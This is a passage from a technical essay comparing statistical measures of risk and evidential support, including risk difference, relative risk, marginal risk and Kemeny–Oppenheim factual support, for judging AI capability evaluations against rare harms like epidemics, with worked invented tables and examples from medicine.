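Doctors often use the reciprocal of the risk difference, called the "number needed to treat". If a treatment lowers a risk by 1 percentage point, 100 people must take it for one to benefit. Stegenga gives the example of alendronate, a drug for bone density. In a four-year trial of women at high risk, 2% of the control group had a hip fracture, compared with 1% of those on the drug. Publicity for the drug cited a 50% reduction, but 100 women had to take it for four years to prevent one fracture. For gemfibrozil, the number needed to treat is about 71 men over five years.

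The equivalent for a capability flag is the number of flagged cases per additional harm:

Flagged cases per additional harm = 1 / risk difference

In the invented table of 1,000 cases, the risk difference is about 7.3 percentage points, or one additional harm for every 14 flagged cases. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 20 in 100,000 for a flagged model and 1 in 100,000 for an unflagged one, the difference is one additional epidemic a year for about every 5,300 flagged models in use.

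Multiplying this number by the cost of safeguards per model gives the cost of preventing one harm, provided that the safeguards remove the whole risk difference. At $10 million per model, preventing one epidemic would cost about $53 billion, which is worthwhile if an epidemic costs $100 billion. This is the same test as before, but it is easier to explain to a board or a legislature.

The number of cases per additional harm depends on the unit of observation, so anyone who quotes it has to give the unit and the period. If each model has 10 million users and a case is one user for one year, the same risk amounts to one additional epidemic for every 53 billion cases. The number is also awkward when the data are too thin to show whether the risk difference is positive. If the plausible range runs from 1 fewer to 19 more harms per 100,000 flagged cases, it includes zero, where the number of cases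 per additional harm is infinite. A range for the risk difference itself is easier to read.

Stegenga considers the objection that a small difference can matter a great deal in a large population. If ten million people take a drug that lowers the risk of death by 1 percentage point, it saves 100,000 lives. He replies that an individual patient wants a reasonable chance of benefiting, and that such a drug almost never offers one. This reply may be fair for a patient choosing a treatment, but it is weak when applied to AI models. Most people at risk from an epidemic do not choose the safeguards, and a developer or regulator acting on their behalf should care about the total number of lives saved.

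### Chains of causes and unrelated effects

In their third argument, Sprenger and Stegenga treat the measures as ways to express the strength of a cause. They want the strength of a chain of causes to follow from the strength of its links. The risk difference has this property, since multiplying the differences for the links gives the difference for the whole chain.

Suppose that a capability affects the risk of an epidemic only by making it more likely that somebody produces a dangerous pathogen. Let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of production with and without the capability. Let r₁ and r₀ be the probabilities of an epidemic with and without production, where r₀ is above zero because epidemics also arise naturally. Then

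Risk with the capability = q₁ × r₁ + (1 − q₁) × r₀ = r₀ + q₁ × (r₁ − r₀)

Risk without the capability = r₀ + q₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

Risk difference = (q₁ − q₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

There is no such formula for ratios. In the two invented cases below, each link has the same ratio, but the ratio for the whole chain differs.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of production, without and with the capability | 1%, 5% | 10%, 50% |
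| Probability of an epidemic, without and with production | 0.1%, 10.1% | 0.1%, 10.1% |
| Ratios of the two links | 5 and 101 | 5 and 101 |
| Risk of an epidemic, without and with the capability | 0.2%, 0.6% | 1.1%, 5.1% |
| Relative risk for the whole chain | 3 | 4.6 |
| Product of the two differences | 4% × 10% = 0.4% | 40% × 10% = 4% |

Multiplication also explains why a striking laboratory result can mean only a small increase in the risk of harm. In the second case, the capability raises the probability of production by 40 percentage points but the probability of an epidemic by only 4. Another step with a difference of 10 points would reduce that increase to 0.4 points.

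The multiplication requires that the intermediate step be the only route from the capability to the harm, and that the capability not change what happens after that step. Both conditions are doubtful for AI misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI raised the number of attackers and the damage per success as well as the chance of success, so no single link captures its effect. Ratios also work better than the argument suggests when the harm can't happen without the intermediate step. If the definition of the harm excludes natural epidemics, r₀ may be zero, in which case the relative risk for the whole chain is q₁ / q₀.

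The other half of the argument concerns unrelated effects. Suppose a cyber capability raises the yearly probability of a major attack on a power grid from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the region has a 10% chance of a severe heatwave each year, whatever attackers do. The probability of an attack and a heatwave in the same year rises from 0.01% to 0.03%. The relative risk is 3 both for the attack alone and for the combination, while the risk difference falls from 0.2 to 0.02 percentage points. Sprenger and Stegenga object that the unchanged ratio wrongly suggests that the capability affects the heatwave, and that it makes results easier to manipulate. Someone could announce that the capability triples the risk of a blackout during a deadly heatwave.

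This seems to be the weakest of their points. The combination is three times as likely, and saying so does not imply that the capability affects the weather. The constant ratio can be useful, because many definitions of harm require an attack to cause a minimum number of deaths. If the capability has no influence on how deadly an attack is, the relative risk is the same at every minimum.

Risk difference has a clearer advantage when the definition counts either of two harms, instead of requiring both. In the earlier example, counting natural epidemics along with attacks cut the relative risk from 3 to 1.02 but left the risk difference at almost exactly 0.02 percentage points.

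### Marginal risk in AI policy

AI policy already has a difference measure, called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) is an influential early statement of the idea. It concerns open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, and defines their marginal risk as the risk they add to what existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point already create. Its framework requires an analyst to describe the existing risk and defences before claiming that a model increases risk. For example, an open model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so does the internet. The paper applies the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds several incomplete, so they do not by themselves show an increase in risk.

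Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attacks. They suggest, for example, that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

The vocabulary can confuse readers from medicine. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference from a baseline and contrasts it with "absolute risk", meaning the total. Sprenger and Stegenga, however, classify the difference itself as an absolute measure.

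Marginal risk also differs from the risk difference for a flag. It compares the world with a model to the world without it, so it is already a causal quantity of the kind the expected-utility proof requires. To estimate it, Murray and colleagues first put numbers on each step of a scenario without AI, using historical frequencies where they can, and then estimate what AI adds.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part. According to Williams and colleagues, a developer might compare a new model with human performance, with the technology of some earlier year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in saying which baseline they use. Suppose that the yearly risk of some harm was 1 in 100,000 before modern AI, and that each of ten successive models adds another 1 in 100,000.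 If a developer may add up to 2 in 100,000 over the models already available, all ten pass, even though the total risk grows to 11 in 100,000. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry undetected. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would show the increase of 10 in 100,000.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline raises further problems. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline in some form. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its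 safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that a company could verify OpenAI's condition, since it would have to assess the capabilities and safeguards of a model it does not control. They add that some risks grow with the number of users, and that an attacker might combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and complains that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Arithmetic gives this complaint some support. Suppose that each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%, and without any one developer it would still be 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain. The "but-for" test that Koessler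 and colleagues borrow from law asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. It has the same problem when either of two models would have been enough to cause the harm.

These figures are correct for one developer acting alone. A government that could stop all three would reduce the risk by 99.2 points, so it should use that difference. Marginal risk is misleading when a regulator uses a single company's baseline, or when every company treats the others' conduct as fixed.

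### Small differences and large stakes

A risk difference of 1 in 100,000 looks negligible, even when the harm is an epidemic that kills a million people. Critics can fairly say that readers will dismiss such a small number, much as they overreact to a large ratio.

The standard reply follows from the proof, which accounts for severity through the loss, L. The developer compares the difference with c / L, so a larger loss lowers the threshold. If the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, a difference of 1 in 100,000 is an expected loss of $100 million per model per year. In lives, it is ten expected deaths per model per year. On this view, the difference should be small for a rare harm, and the mistake is to judge it without considering the size of the loss.

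Other industries act on risks this small. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable only below 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in 100,000 falls between those limits, which apply to the death of one person.

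Defining harms narrowly can make any risk difference look small. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. If a developer divided the risk from a model into 50 scenarios and applied the combined limit to each, it could approve almost 50 times the intended risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise stricter limits for narrower categories of harm and for shorter periods.

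The reply also assumes that someone can estimate the potential loss. If a developer doesn't know whether the loss would be $100 billion or $10 trillion, the risk difference needed to justify the safeguards is also uncertain by a factor of 100. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical settings, partly because some harms are hard to quantify.

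Estimating the difference may be even harder. An analyst might be fairly confident that a capability makes an attack five times as likely to succeed, but not know whether the yearly risk was originally 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The difference could then be anything from 4 in 10 million to 4 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues regard the lack of reliable risk estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

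## The case for factual support

To estimate factual support, an analyst needs only some idea of how much more often an evaluation flags harmful cases than harmless ones. Unlike the risk difference, it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the harm was beforehand.

### Support and credibility

In *Degree of Factual Support* (1952), Kemeny and Oppenheim tried to make precise the intuitive idea of how strongly the known facts support a hypothesis. They distinguished this from the hypothesis's credibility, meaning how probable it is all things considered, and illustrated the difference with Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory implies that gravity bends light, but nobody had observed this before 1919, so the evidence until then supported the theory much more than it supported this prediction. Yet anyone who assigned the theory a credibility of 80% had to assign at least 80%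 to everything that follows from it, including the bending of light, even though that prediction had very little factual support of its own.

Capability flags tend to produce the reverse combination, in which a flag strongly supports the hypothesis that harm will follow but the harm remains very improbable.

### From conditions to a formula

Kemeny and Oppenheim argued from conditions of adequacy in the language of formal logic. A shorter version, in terms of the hit rate (x) and the false-alarm rate (y), shows where their formula comes from. It needs four conditions:

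- The measure depends only on x and y.
- Multiplying x and y by the same number leaves it unchanged. If a developer published a random half of its flags, both rates would halve, but each published flag would be as informative as before. In Kemeny and Oppenheim's terminology, such a function is homogeneous to degree 0.
- A flag counts against "no harm" exactly as strongly as it counts for "harm", so swapping x and y reverses the sign.
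- The measure rises with x and falls with y. It is −1 if the evaluation never flags a harmful case, and 1 if it never flags a harmless one.

By the second condition, only the proportion between x and y matters, so the measure depends on the share s = x / (x + y). The third condition makes it 0 when the two rates are equal, which is when s is one half. The fourth makes it −1 when s is 0, and 1 when s is 1. The straight line through these three points is 2s − 1, which gives

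Factual support = 2x / (x + y) − 1 = (x − y) / (x + y)

The four conditions do not require a straight line, since the cube of this expression also satisfies them. They determine how evaluations rank, but not how far apart their values are.

The share s is also the risk after a flag if the base rate is 50%, because Bayes' theorem then gives x / (x + y). So for someone who had considered harm and no harm equally likely before a flag, factual support is the probability of harm minus the probability of no harm after it.

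### Likelihood ratio and weight of evidence

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the false-alarm rate expresses factual support in terms of the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

Factual support = (LR − 1) / (LR + 1)

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of harm. The statistician I. J. Good preferred its logarithm, which he called the weight of evidence.

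| Likelihood ratio | Factual support | Weight of evidence (base 10) | Risk after a flag, base rate 1% | Risk after a flag, base rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.905 | 1.30 | 16.8% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 91% | 0.99% |

A likelihood ratio of 1/5 gives −0.667, the negative of the value for 5. The measures in the first three columns always rank evaluations in the same order (all three put evaluation B above A), so any argument about ranking that supports one of them supports all three. *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) calls such measures "ordinally equivalent".

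### Separating the flag from the base rate

An outcome can be highly probable given some evidence even if the evidence doesn't support it. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) gives the example of ripe grapes and earthquakes. If the chance of no earthquake tomorrow is 99.9%, it is still 99.9% given that the grapes are ripe, so the grapes don't support the forecast. Similarly, if any widely used model is almost certain to be involved in a minor cyberattack, the risk after a flag will be high even if evaluators assign flags at random.

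Many philosophers avoid this by comparing the risk after a flag with the base rate. Rudolf Carnap used the difference, P(H | F) − P(H), and others use the ratio, P(H | F) / P(H). If the flag is uninformative, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. If it is informative, both measures change with the base rate, as the table shows for an evaluation with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

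| Base rate | Risk after a flag | Difference from base rate (points) | Ratio to base rate | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 47% | 37 | 4.7 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 89% | 39 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 8.6 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

The best argument for factual support is that two analysts who disagree about the likelihood of an epidemic by a factor of 1,000 can still agree on how much evidence the flag adds. Each can then apply the likelihood ratio to their own odds. With either of the other two measures, their disagreement about epidemics alone would make them disagree about the evaluation. The ratio to the base rate is a partial exception for rare harms, because it approaches the likelihood ratio (here 8) as the base rate approaches zero.

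Carnap's difference also depends on the share of cases without a flag. Lu shows that it equals the risk difference multiplied by that share. In the invented table of 1,000 cases, that is 7.25 points × 0.893, or about 6.5 points. If developers flagged more models and the two risks stayed the same, Carnap's difference would fall.

Another argument concerns evaluators who run several tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Confirmation* describes a condition called modularity. If two results are independent among harmful cases, and also among harmless ones, the support from one should not depend on whether we already know the other. Given some basic assumptions, only the likelihood ratio and measures that rank evidence in the same order meet this condition. If a question set has a likelihood ratio of 5, a laboratory task has one of 4, and their results are independent in this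 way, their joint likelihood ratio is 20, whatever the base rate. But independence is a strong assumption. Two tests that draw on the same published protocols will often make the same mistakes, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

Other attractive conditions single out other measures. If evidence must always favour whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, the ratio to the base rate is the only option, up to ordinal equivalence. Carnap's difference follows from a condition about combining rival hypotheses. These conditions are incompatible with one another, so we can't choose a measure by requiring all of them.

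### Rival measures and the symmetry tests

The choice of measure affects conclusions as well as numbers. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, found that many arguments in confirmation theory depend on which measure is used, though the people making them usually don't say so.

Adding an irrelevant prediction to a hypothesis weakens its support as measured by Carnap's difference and factual support, but not as measured by the ratio to the base rate. Suppose the evaluation in the last table flags a model, the base rate of a major attack is 1%, and there is an independent 10% chance of a heatwave. Changing the hypothesis from "an attack" to "an attack and a heatwave" cuts Carnap's difference from 6.5 points to 0.65 and lowers factual support from 0.778 to 0.765, while the ratio to the base rate stays at 7.5.

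Robert Nozick's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, can rank two tests in the opposite order from factual support. Lu (2020), in *Channels’ Confirmation and Predictions’ Confirmation*, compares a test that detects 10% of infections and has a 1% false-alarm rate with one that detects every infection but has a 90% false-alarm rate. Nozick's measure is slightly higher for the second test, at 0.10 against 0.09, while factual support is 0.82 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A positive result from the first test is stronger evidence of infection, because it multiplies the odds by 10, while a positive from the second multiplies them by 1.1. A negative result from the second test rules infection out, but factual support for a positive result does not reflect this.

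Ellery Eells and Fitelson proposed screening measures by their symmetries. For example, when a card is drawn from a full pack, the hypothesis might be that it is black and the evidence that it is the seven of spades.

| Evidence | Hypothesis | Factual support |
|---|---|---|
| It is the seven of spades | It is black | 1 |
| It is the seven of spades | It is red | −1 |
| It is not the seven of spades | It is black | −0.02 |
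| It is black | It is the seven of spades | 0.34 |
| It is not the seven of spades | It is red | 0.02 |

Factual support meets all four of Eells and Fitelson's conditions. They hold that evidence should support a hypothesis exactly as much as it undermines the opposite hypothesis, as in the first two rows. They reject three other symmetries. Learning that the card is the seven of spades should count for black more strongly than learning that it is not the seven of spades counts against black. Support also should not stay the same when evidence and hypothesis trade places, or when both are negated.

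According to Lu, only three of nine common measures pass the test: factual support, the weight of evidence, and Z, which for positive evidence is the increase in probability as a share of the largest possible increase. This seems to be a mistake, because Carnap's difference also passes. It is 50 points when the seven of spades is evidence for black, −50 when the same card is evidence about red, and within 2 points of zero in the other three rows. The test does rule out the ratio to the base rate, which is 2 both when the seven of spades is evidence for black and when black is evidence for the seven of spades.

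Relative risk and risk difference also fail as measures of support. The probability that a card is black is 100% if it is the seven of spades and 49% if it is not, a difference of 51 points. Treating "not the seven of spades" as the evidence gives −51 points, as if the two pieces of evidence were equally strong. An epidemiologist could fairly reply that these measures are meant to compare two groups and should reverse when the groups are swapped. The symmetry tests are a reason not to interpret either measure as the strength of a piece of evidence, but they are no objection to using a risk difference to decide on safeguards.

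Psychologists have also studied which measure best matches people's judgements of support. In a 2007 experiment by Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues, students knew the mix of black and white balls in each of two urns, but not which urn the experimenter was drawing from. After each draw, they rated how much it supported the hypothesis that the experimenter was using a particular urn. Z and measures based on the likelihood ratio were among those that tracked the ratings best. This suggests that factual support is close to what people ordinarily mean by support. But the two urns were equally likely at the start, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people judge evidence for something with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

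Some philosophers doubt that there is a single right measure of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists recent defenders of three measures: Carnap's difference, the weight of evidence and Z. It also cites Hájek and Joyce's suggestion that different measures may capture complementary notions of support.

### A good test and a poor prediction

The most obvious complaint about factual support is that it can be near 1 even when the risk is tiny. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, factual support is 0.998, but no harm follows 99 of every 100 flags. A hurried reader could easily mistake 0.998 for a probability.

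Defenders can answer that evidence may support a hypothesis without making it probable. According to the blog Error Statistics, Carnap noticed that "to confirm" can mean either making a hypothesis firm or making it firmer. A positive test for a rare disease makes the diagnosis more probable but may still leave it improbable. This distinction answers the logical complaint, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the risk.

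Lu's criticism starts from the same gap. He describes a medical test as a channel, the communication engineer's term for whatever carries a signal from a source to a receiver. The source here is the patient's true condition, and the signal received is the test result. In his view, the likelihood ratio and factual support assess the channel, and a separate measure should assess the prediction that a particular patient is infected. In a preprint of the 2020 paper, Lu considers an HIV test with a hit rate of 91.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Its factual support is 0.998 for everyone. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result means a 99% chance of infection in a group where 10% have the virus, 65% where 0.2% have it, and 8.4% where 0.01% have it. (The preprint prints the last figure as 0.0084, apparently a misplaced decimal.)

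For predictions, Lu proposes

Prediction measure = (true alarms − false alarms) / (the larger of the two)

The measure is positive only when harm is more likely than not after a flag. The invented table of 1,000 cases has 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so the measure is (8 − 99) / 99, or −0.92, even though the evaluation's factual support is 0.78. On Lu's account, the evaluation is a fairly good channel, but "this flagged model will lead to harm" is a bad prediction. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) therefore recommends both kinds of measure for medical tests.

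Lu's main comparison concerns Covid-19 in Wuhan in early 2020. Doctors first relied on a nucleic acid test, which missed many infections, and later added CT scans. Lu estimated the accuracy of both from published studies and news reports.

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Support of a positive result for infection | Support of a negative result for no infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acid test | 50% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.31 |
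| CT scan | 80% | 25% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

When the nucleic acid test was negative and the scan positive, the doctors came to diagnose an infection. Factual support matches their diagnosis, because the positive scan (0.52) is stronger evidence than the negative test (0.31). Lu reports that most of the nine measures he tried would have led to a different diagnosis in at least one case of conflicting results. But Carnap's difference also matched the doctors' diagnoses, and Lu excludes it only by adding a rule to disregard any result with a value below 0.2. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for factual support over Carnap's measure than it first appears.

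It also shows the limits of a channel measure. Lu assumes that 25% of the patients were infected. If the two tests err independently, a negative nucleic acid test and a positive scan multiply the odds of infection by about 1.7, which raises the probability only to 36%, so most patients with these results would not have been infected. Diagnosing them as infected could still be sensible, because a missed infection does more damage than a false alarm. Lu gives this as his reason for not using the prediction measure here, but neither measure accounts for how much damage each error does.

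### Crowding near 1

Very good evaluations get similar factual support scores even when their likelihood ratios differ greatly. Raising the likelihood ratio from 1 to 5 adds 0.667 to the score, while raising it from 20 to 1,000 adds only 0.093, from 0.905 to 0.998. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the second increase raises the risk after a flag about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to almost 1%. Someone comparing only the two scores might well conclude that the evaluations are about equally good.

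The ranking is still correct, but the spacing is only the simplest choice that fits the conditions. If the distances between values are meant to be meaningful, as they are between temperatures in Celsius, there is an argument for a different scale. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only good candidate.

Lu prefers a scale that ends at 1 because it shows how far a test is from the best possible one, and because he finds logarithms less intuitive. His preference is reasonable for comparing ordinary medical tests. For very rare harms, though, the most important differences are often between likelihood ratios in the hundreds and those in the thousands, and these differences change factual support only in the third decimal place. An evaluator would do better to publish the likelihood ratio itself, from which anyone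 can calculate the other two measures.

Values near 1 are also unreliable when the sample is small. Suppose an evaluation has a known hit rate of 30% and raises no false alarms in 20 harmless cases. Its measured factual support is 1, the maximum. But at the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, which would make factual support only 0.37. Lu recommends reporting an interval for small samples.

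### Changing the population

Factual support is independent of the base rate only if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. In medicine, these rates can differ between groups of patients, for instance because advanced disease is easier to detect. *Value of Diagnostic Tests in World of COVID-19* warned that the pandemic had undermined the external validity of diagnostic tests, meaning how well their measured accuracy carries over to other settings.

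AI evaluations are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose an evaluation detects 95% of the harmful cases in which the model shows its capability readily, but only 40% of those in which an attacker has to use special tools to elicit it. The hit rate is 84% if four-fifths of harmful cases are of the first kind, but 51% if only one-fifth are. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, factual support drops from 0.79 to 0.67, although the evaluation is unchanged.

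The false-alarm rate is even easier to shift. Adding to the invented table 1,000 unflagged models that are too weak for anyone to use in an attack halves the false-alarm rate, from 10% to about 5%. The likelihood ratio doubles from 8 to 16, and factual support rises from 0.78 to 0.88. But the flagged models are no more dangerous than before, and the risk after a flag is still 7.5%. This resembles the raven paradox, in which a piece of white chalk seems to support the claim that all ravens are black, because it is neither black nor a raven. To prevent such padding, an evaluator has to define in advance which models count as cases, and should leave out those no one would think of testing.

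When harm is very rare, nearly all cases are harmless, so the false-alarm rate is almost the same as the share of all cases that are flagged. The likelihood ratio then can't be much higher than 1 divided by that share. Even if every harm follows a flag, factual support can hardly exceed 0.33 when half of all models in use are flagged, and about 0.05 when 90% are. A flag's factual support will therefore tend to fall as capabilities spread. The low figure is correct, because the flag no longer distinguishes between models, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that the capability is harmless.

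## When the measures disagree about rare harms

Of the two invented evaluations, A has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and B has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the harm occurs in 0.1% of cases, a million cases contain 1,000 harms, and the two evaluations sort the cases as follows.

| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms flagged | 990 | 300 |
| Harms missed | 10 | 700 |
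| False alarms | 199,800 | 9,990 |
| Harmless cases not flagged | 799,200 | 989,010 |
| Risk after a flag | 0.493% | 2.92% |
| Risk without a flag | 0.00125% | 0.0707% |
| Relative risk | 394 | 41 |
| Risk difference (points) | 0.49 | 2.84 |
| Factual support | 0.66 | 0.94 |

A's relative risk is almost ten times B's, but B has the higher risk difference and the higher factual support.

### What happens as the base rate falls

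Write b for the base rate, s for the hit rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Then

Risk after a flag = bs / [bs + (1 − b)a]

Risk without a flag = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

Now let b approach zero while s and a stay fixed. Harmful cases become so few that they hardly affect the number of flagged or unflagged cases, so the two denominators approach a and 1 − a:

Risk after a flag ≈ bs / a

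Risk without a flag ≈ b(1 − s) / (1 − a)

In the relative risk, b cancels:

Relative risk → s(1 − a) / [a(1 − s)]

In the risk difference it does not:

Risk difference ≈ b × [s/a − (1 − s)/(1 − a)] = b(s − a) / [a(1 − a)]

Factual support, (s − a) / (s + a), never contained b, so it stays the same.

Medical statisticians call the limit of the relative risk the diagnostic odds ratio. It is the odds of a flag among harmful cases divided by the odds of a flag among harmless ones, which is 396 for A and 42 for B. The risk difference approaches 4.9 × b for A and 29.3 × b for B. Both differences approach zero as harm becomes rarer, but B's remains about six times as large as A's, so the two measures continue to disagree however rare the harm is.

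Epidemiologists use the same limit when they treat an odds ratio as an approximate relative risk for a rare disease. The approximation needs the harm to be rare among flagged cases too, because

Relative risk = odds ratio × (1 − risk after a flag) / (1 − risk without a flag)

At a base rate of 1%, the risk after a flag from B is already 23%, and B's relative risk is 33 instead of 42.

| Base rate | Relative risk, A | Relative risk, B | Risk difference, A (points) | Risk difference, B (points) |
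|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 396 | 42 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 0.1% | 394 | 41 | 0.49 | 2.84 |
| 1% | 377 | 33 | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 256 | 11 | 35 | 70 |
| 50% | 67 | 2.3 | 82 | 55 |

The two risk differences are equal at a base rate of about 31%. Above that, A has both the higher relative risk and the higher risk difference. So rarity can make these two measures disagree when they would agree about a common harm. Relative risk and factual support rank A and B in opposite orders at every base rate, so rarity doesn't cause their disagreement.

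Meteorologists have long had to judge forecasts of rare events. Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure base-rate independent if it can be calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alone. Factual support and the odds ratio meet this definition, but relative risk and risk difference do not. In one of their invented examples, a forecasting system keeps a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5% while the base rate rises from 10% in one period to 30% in the next. Although the system has not changed, the relative risk falls from 11 to 4.9, which looks like a decline in quality, and the risk difference rises from 50 to 66 percentage points, which looks like an improvement.

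One argument for base-rate independence is that forecasters do not control how many events occur, so that number shouldn't affect the assessment of their skill. This is convincing for judging the people who design an evaluation, but less so for planning safeguards, because the number of harms to expect depends on how many people attempt them.

### Missed harms and false alarms

If A missed 20 of the 1,000 harms instead of 10, only ten cases in a million would change, but its relative risk would halve, from 394 to 195. Its risk difference would barely move, from 0.492 to 0.486 points, and its factual support would stay at 0.66. If B raised half as many false alarms, its relative risk and risk difference would both roughly double, to 80 and 5.6 points. The relative risk thus responds strongly to both missed harms and false alarms, while the risk difference responds mainly to false alarms.

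The difference and the ratio can disagree because the risk without a flag is very small when the harm is rare. If a flag is informative, that risk cannot exceed the base rate. Subtracting it from the risk after a flag changes little, but dividing by it can change the result greatly. B's risk after a flag is about six times A's, which gives B the larger difference. But B's risk without a flag is about 57 times A's, so A has the larger ratio.

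At a base rate of 50%, the risk without a flag is no longer negligible for B, at 41%, compared with about 1% for A. Subtracting it from the risk after a flag leaves a difference of 55 points for B (down from 97%) and 82 points for A (down from 83%).

A ratio can depend heavily on the unflagged cases. Suppose an evaluation flags every harmful case and 99% of harmless ones, again with a base rate of 0.1%. The few cases it doesn't flag are all harmless, so the relative risk is infinite. Yet the risk after a flag is 0.101%, hardly above the base rate, and factual support is 0.005, so a flag is nearly useless for predicting harm.

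Factual support has the opposite weakness, because it equals 1 whenever there are no false alarms, however many harms the evaluation misses. Lu notes that some researchers want a measure to reach its maximum only when there are no errors of either kind. Risk difference meets this requirement, because it is 100 points only if harm follows every flag and never occurs without one. For rare harms, however, it can still be close to 100 points when the evaluation misses almost all of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, an evaluation that flags only one in every thousand harms and raises no false alarms has a risk difference of 99.9 points.

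### When the rankings must agree

Write r for the risk after a flag, w for the risk without one, and q for the share of cases flagged.

If two evaluations have the same w, and it is above zero, relative risk (r / w) and risk difference (r − w) rank them in the same order, because both rise with r. Factual support can still rank them differently if the base rates differ. Suppose that w is 0.1% for two harms. An evaluation for the first harm flags half of all cases, and the risk after a flag is 1%. An evaluation for the second flags 1% of cases, and the risk after a flag is 0.5%. The first evaluation has the higher relative risk (10 against 5) and the higher risk difference (0.9 against 0.4 percentage points), but the lower factual support (0.29 against 0.66).

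For a single harm with a fixed base rate b, factual support always ranks evaluations in the same order as r, the risk after a flag. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio, so a higher r requires a higher likelihood ratio, which also raises factual support. Factual support is higher for B at every base rate because a flag from B always leaves harm more probable than a flag from A does.

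All three measures agree if the base rate and the share of cases flagged are both the same. The base rate is an average of the two risks, b = qr + (1 − q)w, which gives

w = (b − qr) / (1 − q)

So as r rises, w must fall. Both changes increase the ratio and the difference, and factual support rises with r because b is fixed. If two teams each flag the tenth of models that scored highest on their own test, the team whose flags catch more of the harms has the better evaluation on all three measures.

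For a single harm, the measures also agree if one evaluation has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than the other, because each advantage raises r and lowers w. They can therefore disagree only when one evaluation misses fewer harms and the other raises fewer false alarms.

Risk difference and factual support conflict with each other less often than either conflicts with relative risk. For informative flags, w lies between zero and the base rate, b, so subtracting it can shift the comparison between two evaluations of the same harm by at most b. The two measures must therefore agree if the evaluations' risks after a flag differ by more than b. For a very rare harm, they can disagree only if the two likelihood ratios differ by less than about 1. For example, an evaluation with a hit rate of 0.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% has a likelihood ratio of 10, while one with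 rates of 95% and 10% has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Factual support is slightly higher for the first (0.818 against 0.810), but the risk difference is higher for the second (about 9.4 × b against 9.0 × b).

A further condition uses the relative risk of the opposite outcome. Epidemiologists can count deaths or survivors, and the choice can change which of two groups seems to have the stronger effect. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) defines a second ratio for the opposite outcome, which in the present notation is

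R* = (1 − w) / (1 − r)

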